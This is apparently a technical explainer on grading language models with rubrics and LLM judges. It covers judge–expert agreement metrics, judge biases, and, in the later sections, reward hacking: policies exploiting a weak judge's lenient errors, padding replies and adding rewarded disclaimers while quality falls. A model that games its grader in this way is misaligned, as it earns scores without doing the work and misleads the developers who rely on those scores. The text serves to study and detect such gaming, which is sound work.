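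The HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a policy learned to exploit this cheap judge's errors. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem, since the questions have fixed answers. It is therefore better evidence that training on rubrics taught the policy something beyond how to get high scores from one judge.

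Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with reward models. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score pairs of answers against them. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the preferred answers using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without scoring new answers during training. For comparison, they also chose the preferred answers using two leading reward models, and using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without a checklist.

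| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Only the checklist improved on the starting model in every column, and it did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response satisfies stated requirements. The Skywork reward model did better on the two general chat benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklist itself clearly helped, since the same judge without one made the policy worse on all four benchmarks.

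The checklist scores were also less accurate than either reward model on the original RewardBench. On its safety questions, they were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Again, the less accurate grader produced a better policy, at least for following instructions, but Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not a substitute for safety training.

Checklists also take more computing time to apply. The team sampled 25 marks from the judge for each criterion and averaged them, which took about four days on eight high-end processors. With five marks per criterion, grading took less than half as long and worked about as well on two instruction-following benchmarks, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

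## Checking that the grader agrees with experts

A rubric score is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts on the individual criteria. A developer can check those verdicts by having experts grade a sample of the same outputs and comparing the results. The overall agreement rate is not enough, because a judge can agree with experts 90% of the time and still give credit for a third of the criteria that the answers fail.

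### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample outputs from the models that the judge will grade, covering every kind of task and both good and poor work.
2. Have at least two experts mark each criterion as met or not met, without seeing each other's marks, the judge's marks or the name of the model.
3. Give the judge the same outputs and compare its verdicts with the experts' one by one.
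4. Correct the rubric or the judge's instructions, depending on what caused the disagreements.
5. Repeat the check on fresh outputs.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) illustrates the first three steps. Its researchers drew three items at random for each of 53 diseases and conditions, and three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics marked the answers. Their independence matters because someone who wrote a criterion knows what it is supposed to require and may not notice that its wording requires something else. The physicians' majority vote served as the reference for each criterion. All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the grader handles other models' answers equally well.

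Comparing total scores instead of individual verdicts can hide many errors. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, where the emergency number, medicines and guidelines differ. An automated grader scored 18 models twice, once with the adapted version and once with a plain machine translation. Total scores from the two versions ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical order). But where the text of a criterion had changed, the grader gave opposite verdicts under the two versions 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when it marked the same material again.

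When the judge's grades differ from the experts', the right correction depends on whether the experts agree with each other. If they disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and new instructions for the judge won't fix that. Anthropic applies a similar test to whole tasks, which should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently. If the experts agree and the judge doesn't, the judge may need clearer instructions or worked examples.

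Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the effect of such examples using Autorubric, their open-source framework for grading with rubrics. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash graded college students' chemistry answers that people had already marked. It matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and on 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Rechecking only the original mistakes would therefore have overestimated the benefit, which is one reason to repeat the whole check on fresh outputs. During training, a developer has to keep repeating the check because the policy's outputs change and the judge's errors can grow.

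### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge each give 200 verdicts on the same criteria, with these results:

| | Judge says met | Judge says not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says met | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Expert says not met | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The judge and the expert agree on 180 of the 200 verdicts, so their raw agreement is 90%. The expert marked 85% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked everything as met without reading the answers would reach 85% agreement, only 5 points lower.

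The formula for Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, the expert and the judge each mark 85% of the criteria as met. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both mark 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the criteria as met and 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% as not met, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which means that agreement is about 61% of the way from chance to perfect.

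Medical benchmarks often report macro F1 instead. F1 measures how well the judge identifies one kind of verdict. It is twice the number of times both graders gave that verdict, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. For "met", this is 320 ÷ (320 + 20), or 0.94. For "not met", it is 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.80. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because it counts both verdicts equally, however rare one of them is.

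| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that marks everything as met |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Unmet criteria that receive credit | 33% | 100% |

The last row is often the most useful for a developer because it gives the false positive rate directly. In the example, the judge gives credit for 10 of the 30 criteria that the expert marked as unmet.

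Kappa can also mislead when a developer compares datasets with different proportions of met criteria, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the expert and the judge had each marked half of the criteria as met, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

It also helps to check which cases each agreement figure includes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, even though its raw agreement was 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. However, the raw figure leaves out every pair the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. With no ties and an even split between the two answers, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, so the ties probably explain part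 of the gap.

All these figures also have sampling error. For an agreement rate p measured on n independent verdicts, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 90% agreement on 200 verdicts, the margin is about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. If a change to the judge's instructions raised agreement from 90% to 92%, the increase could easily be noise. The false positive rate in the example has a margin of about 17 points because it is based on only 30 verdicts. The real margins are usually wider than the formula gives, because one confusing answer can affect the verdicts on several of its criteria.

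### When right answers are rare

A grader with low error rates can still produce mostly false passes if few of the answers are right. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and marks 10,000 answers:

| Answers that are right | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passes that are false | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% | 96.5% |
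| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% | 98.0% |

The grader's two error rates are the same in every row. But in the last row it passes 2% of the 9,900 wrong answers, and those 198 outnumber the right answers it passes. Overall accuracy rises slightly from row to row, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the grader was improving while its passes became less trustworthy.

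This matters most on the hardest tasks. With this grader, a model that solves 1% of a set of problems would score 2.9%, and a model that solves none would score 2.0% from grading errors alone.

The result also depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is hard to measure. If the grader passed 2 of 100 wrong answers in a check, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. At that rate, 40% of the passes in the middle row would be false. Experts can estimate the share of false passes more directly by checking a random sample of the outputs that passed. This estimate applies to the actual mix of answers, so the developer has to repeat it whenever that mix changes, for example when moving to harder questions.

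### How far experts agree with each other

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to match them perfectly. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians independently marked 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. Developers therefore treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling and check how close the judge's agreement with experts comes to it.

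HealthBench's developers made this comparison using 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both comparisons. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and obtained a similar macro F1 of 0.707.

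The grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but this is a modest achievement because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so harsh or lenient physicians were not the main problem. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case. The physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and disagreed about borderline ones. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, the kind of advice that the patient with the tight chest needs.

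Missing information is one cause of disagreement that developers can address. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it had no such uncertainty. The odds didn't change when the medical question itself was uncertain. Adding the missing details to test conversations should therefore help, but only a little, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

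Experts in law and finance have similar difficulties. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 professional questions with rubrics written by experts. To choose a judge, they had two experts and three models mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The table shows each model's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other.

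| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges scored higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, but the differences are too small to say whether the judges or the experts agreed better. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. They also report 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the criteria are valid, but this doesn't measure agreement on whether an answer meets them. Experts can agree that an answer should explain the tax risk and still disagree about whether a particular answer does.

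The PRBench result also shows that the agreement between experts isn't a strict upper limit on a judge's agreement with them. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of verdicts, but a judge that never made a mistake would agree with each of them on 80%. A judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other may therefore still have room to improve. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 90% of the time, which makes it a better reference than any one of them.

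In the medical benchmark with three physicians, the grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for that score included the physicians' average. The second condition makes a mediocre grader easier to accept when the sample is small, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

Whole pieces of professional work are harder to grade than single criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in each occupation ranked the models' work against a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

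OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is one minus the difference between them. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time and with the automated grader 65.7% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the automated grader's improvement over that strategy was at most about three-quarters of the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably.

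A judge that does well on one kind of work may not do well on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on chatbot answers but came twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness. Close agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn well from the judge.

### What else sways a judge

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern because the judge responds to something that should not affect the verdict. The best-known patterns are preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position (first or second), and for answers in the judge's own style.

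A developer can easily measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without the bias should choose the first answer half the time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. The last two were also highly consistent, with a repeat reliability above 0.95. Asking a judge the same question several times therefore won't reveal position bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

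The newest judges seem largely free of this bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The instructions told the judges to ignore the order, which may have helped.

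The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which judge by returning a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Emotional tone affected them even more. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Developers may well be tempted to use these models because they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models.

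Lukassen and colleagues also send the original prompt twice to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency. If a judge changed 12% of its verdicts after a swap but 4% when the prompt stayed the same, they would count only the 8-point difference as bias. They also add some of the cues to the worse answer in some tests and to the better answer in others. Padding the worse answer reveals a judge that favors padding, but a judge that penalizes padding makes extra mistakes only when the better answer is padded.

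The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. But the answers differed in more than length, so the correlation can't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for complete ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was padded with filler or cut short. Most of the five judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text were more vulnerable to wordiness than to position.

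A judge that marks one answer at a time can't favour whichever answer comes first, but it can still overlook excessive length. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether chatbot replies were an appropriate length. It recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. It also gave higher scores than the reference labels overall. A language model wrote both the replies and the labels, so the figures might differ with human labels.

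A judge's preference for its own style is the hardest of these biases to establish, because a strong model's answers may really be better. To tell the difference, a developer needs expert verdicts on the same answers. GDPval included these verdicts, and its GPT-5-based grader agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's most capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that the grader may favour its own kind of output. Experts also found the most capable models' work harder to tell apart from human work, which could lower agreement too, but the grader fell further behind the experts on OpenAI's models than on the others.

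*MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to score their own outputs higher, and *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific and business tasks, proposes ways to reduce judges' preference for particular providers' answers. But *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently prefer models from their own family. Using a judge from a different company than the policy is a sensible precaution, but the developer still has to check which models' answers that judge favours.

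### Making the verdicts more reliable

When a judge marks the whole rubric at once, a good impression on one criterion can raise its marks on the others. A common remedy is to ask the judge about one criterion per call. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and Autorubric makes separate calls by default. This can be expensive, since three judges marking 13 criteria need 39 calls for each answer. None of the configurations that Rao and Callison-Burch compared isolates the effect of separate calls, so their results don't show how much separate calls improve accuracy.

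Another remedy is to let the judge answer "unknown". Anthropic advises this because a judge without enough information may otherwise make up a reason for its verdict. The developer must then decide how to score an "unknown". Suppose a reply to the patient with the tight chest earns the 10 points for emergency care, misses the 3 for stating that nobody can diagnose the cause over chat, and explains the danger so vaguely that the judge answers "unknown" on the 5-point criterion for mentioning the heart. If the program skips that criterion, the score is 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. If it counts the criterion as unmet, the score is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. Skipping makes sense when the criterion or the judge is at fault, but it also gives a higher score to an answer that is too vague to assess.

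A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges, preferably from different model families. As with the three experts, a majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried a panel of three models on their chatbot replies, and it matched the reference labels less often than its best member did. Gemini 3 Flash matched them on 60.4% of decisions, GPT-5.4-nano on 51.0% and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on 19.4%. A majority vote of the three matched them on 57.1%. However, the panel's overall scores were slightly closer to the reference scores than Gemini's alone.

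The other remedies also helped some judges and harmed others. Leaving out the worked examples lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 2.7 points but raised Llama's by 2.1. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote helped Gemini by at most 1.1 points and made GPT-5.4-nano worse. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the choice of judge clearly mattered more than any of these adjustments.

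Two capable judges can give the same tool quite different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI research tools on 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, and ranked the tools in the same order. But Claude gave OpenAI's tool 0.62, while Gemini gave it 0.77. A score therefore means little unless the developer names the judge, and changing judges partway through a project makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones.

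The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those about listing items or giving depth. A second judge can therefore help identify which cases experts should review. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review when judges disagree. Experts still need to review some cases where the judges agree, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

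## Recognising when a model has learned to game its grader

Checking a judge against experts before training can't show how far a policy will later exploit the judge's errors. Once training starts, the score can rise because the policy's work improves, because it games the judge, or both. To tell which is happening, a developer needs, besides the score, a definition of gaming and at least one measurement that the training doesn't directly raise.

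### A strict definition of reward hacking

The classic example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. The designers wanted the agent to follow the track, but it learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups.

A model can still game a reward learned from people. In a 2017 experiment with a reward model built from human preferences, a robot meant to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. A person judging from the same picture could have made the same mistake.

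Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite both cases and offer a formal definition. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

In words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

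Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks two combinations of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. A rubric author who leaves out a few minor criteria is relying on something like this condition.

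That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. On average, it earns half a point from the owner and half a point from the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a full point from the owner and nothing from the proxy. The owner and the proxy rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. Language models are also stochastic (random) policies, since they normally draw each word from a set of probabilities.

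Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score.

The proof is simplest for policies that may pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. We can mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, so that the 0.4 lottery, for example, plays the best policy 40% of the time and the worst policy otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy ties with exactly one of these lotteries. If a policy ties with the 0.4 lottery under the true reward and the 0.6 lottery under the proxy, then the 0.5 lottery beats it on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy. The proxy would then be hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Each policy must therefore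 tie with the same lottery under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

A different argument covers policies that draw a new action at every step from fixed probabilities. The value of such a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies can be drawn as points on a map, with straight contour lines joining those of equal value. Unless the contours of the two rewards are parallel, a small step in the right direction raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The argument needs only a small patch of the map, so it still applies when a developer considers only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

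A useful unhackable proxy can exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, showing that this result fails in the degenerate case where all the policies lie on a single line of the map.

The theorem rules out an incomplete proxy that stays safe however much a model is trained on it, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked in a particular run. Their definition also counts policies that training would never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a workable definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level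 of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

If nearly every proxy can be hacked, developers need to know how far they can train before the damage outweighs the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

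They measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reply that the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over many such replies. It is zero for an unchanged model. With d as its square root, and the starting model's average true reward set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

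best-of-n sampling: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how much of the early optimisation turns into true reward, and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve gives these values:

| d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
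| 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a ÷ (2b), which is 5 here, and falls back to its starting value at d = a ÷ b, which is 10. These numbers only illustrate the curve's shape. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, and d is its square root. Picking the best of 16 replies therefore gives d = 1.35, and the longest run, with 60,000 replies, reached about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion replies.

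On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. The constants aren't interchangeable between the methods, since a = 1 and b = 0.1 would put the reinforcement learning peak at about d = 8,100. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

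Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves, part of every gain in the proxy is noise. When the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, each extra point of proxy brings 0.75 points of true reward on average. The true reward grows more slowly than the proxy, but it keeps growing. A fall needs another cause, such as the policy reaching outputs on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

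Gao and colleagues found that bigger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall, but extra data hardly helped below about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model only made it stop earlier on the same curve, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward and found that the curve's formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit.

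### When the judge gives credit too easily

A developer who trains on a rubric has no gold reward, so Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used their reference panel of three frontier models as a substitute. When the panel and the training judge grade the same replies with the same rubric, their disagreements expose the judge's mistakes. Gaps in the rubric show up when judges that see it are compared with judges that don't.

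Their main measure of judge failure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. Suppose the policy newly earns the 10 points for emergency care, the 5 for mentioning the heart and the 3 for admitting that a chat can't settle the diagnosis. If the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the rate is 5 ÷ 18, or 28%. A credit isn't counted as a failure if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to undercount.

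The earlier medical result, in which the rejected share climbed under a weak judge and stayed level under a strong one, also appeared in science:

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
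| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weak judge at first improved while also gaming the judge, but later the gaming predominated. In medicine, the panel's score for its replies rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Its score on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel grades, followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores work out at 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

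To find out why the judges wrongly gave credit, the team collected all 53,447 cases from the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented replies to the patient with the tight chest.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
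| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the patient to call an ambulance and not to drive | Tells the patient to call an ambulance but doesn't mention driving |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the tightness could come from the heart | "Chest symptoms at 58 are never something to ignore" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Tells the patient to get emergency care now | Discusses in general when chest pain is an emergency |

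The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and in both fields, and they barely changed during training. A developer could therefore use a sample from before training to learn which kinds of error to expect, though not how many. The most common error, at 32.9%, was giving credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion. A rubric's author can prevent this by splitting the criterion.

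### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also raise its score when the judge applies every criterion correctly. The opening section gave an example from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, in which the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the original on 78.4% without it. The rubric-free judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

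| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the makeup of the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of something bad, such as a false statement. The facts a good answer should contain are easier to list than its possible faults, because an answer can mislead or ramble in more ways than anyone could write down.

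During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model had learned to add the disclaimers that the rubric rewarded. These rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges rated the replies no safer than before.

Replies nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among replies to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more inclusion criteria and contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly varied with the inclusion score. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mostly from the extra claims. A policy with better medical knowledge might have added fewer errors.

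These findings need some caution because the rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark down a reply that lists many items but gets several wrong. That standard is sensible, but it closely describes what the trained model did. Judges without this instruction might have preferred the original less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between one-sided rubrics and worse replies is only a correlation. Testing whether the link is causal would require training the same policy with more weight on absence criteria. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The team associates this smaller drop with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its replies deteriorated less.

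The study also relies entirely on single runs with policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its reference is a panel of models, which may make the same mistakes as the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, and its members scored 79 to 81 on macro F1. However, that check used replies that GPT-4 models had written, before any training against a judge.

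In the same check, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The two judges were only about four points apart on ordinary replies, but they differed greatly in how much the policy could exploit them. Choosing a judge by its agreement with experts is therefore risky.

### Signs to watch during training

The most direct sign of gaming is a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a reference panel. At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer a fixed set of held-out prompts and grades the answers with both. A large gap may only mean that the panel is stricter, so the developer tracks how the gap changes. Gaming is likely if the training judge's score keeps rising while the panel's score levels off or falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score was always highest at or near the final checkpoint, so that score alone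 gave no reason to stop training early.

A panel that grades with the same rubric can't reveal gaps in it, so some of the comparisons have to be made without a rubric, preferably by people. It also helps to plot inclusion and absence criteria separately, since a single average would have hidden the decline on the absence criteria.

Growing length is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In medicine, replies grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one; in science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Replies also lengthened under the strong judge while the panel's score was still rising, so growing length does not by itself show gaming, but it is a reason to read the outputs. Limiting length may not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length penalty did not reduce over-optimisation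 and may have made it worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a sign that needs no other judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes unaided with what it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten replies to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy gives to those replies with the rubric in view.
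3. Compute the same average for the same replies with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

The result is normally negative, because the replies are more probable when the policy is shown the rubric. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the result is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the result rises to −0.11. The policy's writing without the rubric is then closer to what it would write with it.

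This works because the policy follows a rubric far better when it is given the rubric than when it has to learn it by trial and error. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored the policy's rubric-guided replies between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while its ordinary replies never passed 0.38. The guided replies therefore make a fairly stable target. The gap between guided and ordinary replies kept narrowing under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it narrowed only until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. The gap's correlation with the panel's score within each run was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

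The gap can't detect a bad rubric, because its target is a reply that follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still narrowing at the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

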